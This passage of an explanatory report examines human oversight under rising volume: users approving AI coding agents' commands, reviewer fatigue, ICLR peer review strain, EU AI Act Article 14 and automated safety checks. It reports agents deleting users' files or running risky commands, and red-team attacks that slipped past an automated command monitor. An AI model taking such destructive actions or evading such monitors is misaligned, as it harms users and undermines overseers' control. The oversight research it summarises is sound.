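It is hard to make people better at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people search more slowly or in pairs. The only one that improved detection was giving searchers periods in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planting extra cases with known answers among the mammograms, and found that this caught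 no more cancers than having two people read each mammogram.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI coding agents write code and also run commands, and a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

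Anthropic also tested how well people spot a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one, without telling the testers what the study measured. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, real users would have to be several times more alert than the testers to catch even half of such commands. Real users seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but some of those rejections will be because they prefer another design, not because they see a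 danger.

People who read an agent's code carefully may not check its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The respondents came from social media and a paid survey site, so they may not represent developers in general.

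Approval prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run any code the script contains.

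People who let an AI agent work without asking for approval may still be supervising it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Anthropic's agent work this way in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (9 per cent, against 5 per cent for new users). Some people evidently replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. However, *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

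People who review finished code show similar changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

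Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

### Peer review under load

Scientific peer review shows what happens to a checking system when submissions grow much faster than the supply of experts. The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers can track both submissions and the supply of experts. The figures for 2019 and 2026 come from Gan. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) provides those for 2027, which count reviews posted by 6 November 2026.

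| | 2019 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | 1,565 | 19,474 | 40,458 |
| Reviews | 4,764 | 75,859 | 125,048 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

ICLR kept to about four reviews per paper until 2026, partly by requiring each paper from 2025 onward to have an author who had registered to review. There are modest signs that reviews became less careful. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, but they were still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, but most of that drop had happened by the 2023 conference, for which authors submitted their papers before ChatGPT came out.

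In 2027 the number of papers submitted to ICLR more than doubled, and its reviewing no longer kept up. Each paper got fewer reviews, but the first round still took about 188 working years, assuming three hours a review. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how well each year's reviews would pick out the best papers, judging a paper's quality by the rating it would get from a very large number of reviewers. The simulated conference rejected 13 per cent of the top tenth of papers in 2023, 17 per cent in 2026 and 25 per cent in 2027.

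Most of the decline in the last year came from having fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. The earlier decline happened because reviewers gave fewer high ratings, which left more papers near the cutoff, where acceptance depends on chance. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023.

Adding more checks of the same kind would not help much. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring 3.9 reviews per paper in 2027 would take about 50 more working years. It would raise the share of accepted papers that belong among the best from 58.5 to only 60.8 per cent.

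Other conferences are also short of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions to its reviewing service for language-technology research rose 62 per cent between the January and May cycles, while the number of reviewers rose 23 per cent. The number of qualified area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews, hardly changed, so each handled 12 papers instead of about seven. The service responded by requiring more reviewing work from authors.

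### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

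Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a general minimum for the number of checks or the time spent on each. Suppose a bank assigns one employee to oversee 10,000 credit decisions in an eight-hour day. The employee would have less than three seconds for each decision but could still override any of them. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

The law does require specific checks for systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so human work grows in step with the number of identifications. However, police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

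Putting a person into every decision may protect people less than it seems to. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 of the EU AI Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it seems to call for a person in each one. But a clerk who clicks "approve" 10,000 times isn't overseeing those decisions, and someone who watches for unusual patterns and can halt the system may provide better oversight in fewer hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and that oversight rules assume reviewers have enough capacity.

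The EU has postponed Article 14, so nobody can yet observe which kind of oversight it will produce. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, an annotated version of *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also weakened a separate duty on organisations, which must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

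The law will probably create some paid work in design, training and monitoring. Where an organisation makes thousands of decisions a day, reviewers seem more likely to sign off as a formality than to check carefully, unless regulators look at how much time they have.

### Ranking outputs by risk

In Gan's example, the checked share fell from 60 to 40 per cent when volume doubled. Organisations could restore the 60 per cent share by returning volume to its original level, by halving the time per check, or by having machines check 40 per cent of outputs instead of 20. Ranking outputs by risk would leave the share at 40 per cent but direct people's time to the outputs where mistakes are most likely or most damaging.

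The Swedish mammography trial provides the best evidence that ranking outputs by risk can work. In its AI group, the 7 per cent of examinations with the highest risk scores contained 85 per cent of the cancers that screening found. Ranking also makes errors more common among the outputs that people see, which should help them notice more of the errors. In the earlier example of a machine screening a firm's transactions, 1 per cent of all transactions were wrong, compared with 15 per cent of those the machine referred to staff.

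Software companies have begun to rank agents' actions in a similar way. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses an AI model to judge actions that its fixed rules do not cover. The model blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it judges, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how many dangerous actions got through.

For peer review, Arbuzov and colleagues propose screening papers with an automatic check and quick judgements of short summaries, then giving full reviews only to the leading ones. They estimate that this would reduce the work for the 2027 papers from 188 working years to about 87. However, a good paper with a poor summary might never get a full review.

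Ranking outputs by risk fails when a serious error looks harmless, such as a currency the AI misread in an otherwise ordinary report. Random samples of low-ranked outputs will reveal only the more frequent errors of this kind. Ranking also cannot keep up with unlimited growth in volume. If volume grows tenfold, the riskiest tenth will be as large as the entire original workload.

### Slowing production

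To limit submissions for 2027, ICLR allowed each author at most 20 papers, of which at most one could have no author qualified to review. ICLR said it would reject excess papers at random until every author was within the limits.

The number of reviewed papers still more than doubled. It might have grown more without the limits, but the 20-paper cap could not have reduced it much by itself, since ICLR says fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded that number the year before. The other limit could affect more papers, because about 20 per cent of submissions in 2026 had no author among the reviewers. Conference organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer.

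Limits have side effects. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that many papers by authors who were not reviewers were excellent, and they worry that qualified researchers will offer to add their names to papers they did not work on. Arbuzov and colleagues object that limits leave the review process unchanged. In their simulated conference, about a third of the accepted papers did not belong among the best, even with the much smaller number of papers in 2023.

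Slowing production works only where somebody controls what gets in. A conference or an open-source project can refuse submissions, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Even a successful limit holds back good work along with bad, which gives up some of the benefit of cheap AI output.

### Making outputs easier to check

People check more carefully when checking is easy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, found that people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An agent could make checking easier by telling the user that a command will delete 340 files instead of showing only the command, and a report could link each figure to the line in the source where it appears.

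When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Reversible actions need less checking because a mistake does less harm if it can be undone. However, an agent cannot undo sending an e-mail or leaking a password.

Explanations written by the AI are a less reliable aid to checkers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An aid helps if it lets the checker compare the output with independent evidence, but it can do harm if it only makes the output more convincing. Some outputs, such as a proposal for a new business strategy, have no source to compare them with.

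### AI-assisted oversight

In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, an automated AI check blocked 89.0 per cent of them, compared with 13.6 per cent for human testers. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 per cent.

The automated check still missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands, so it could let more harm through if people used it to run many more commands. But the testers missed nearly eight times as many, so the number of dangerous commands would have to grow nearly eightfold before the check let through more than they did. Anthropic says that users of the check at organisations that have adopted it produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, a far smaller increase.

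The check does worse against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed synthetic attacks to find the check's weaknesses. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Results against known types of attack may not carry over to new ones.

AI assistance can also create human work. Software at the 2026 conference searched submissions for references to papers that do not exist, but it raised many false alarms, for example over translated titles. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with a flagged reference, according to ICLR (2026). Without the software, the organisers could not have checked every reference in more than 19,000 submissions.

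AI-assisted oversight fails most seriously when the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the share of work that appears verified stays high while errors get through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers are more likely to be careful if they get a few such requests a day instead of hundreds.
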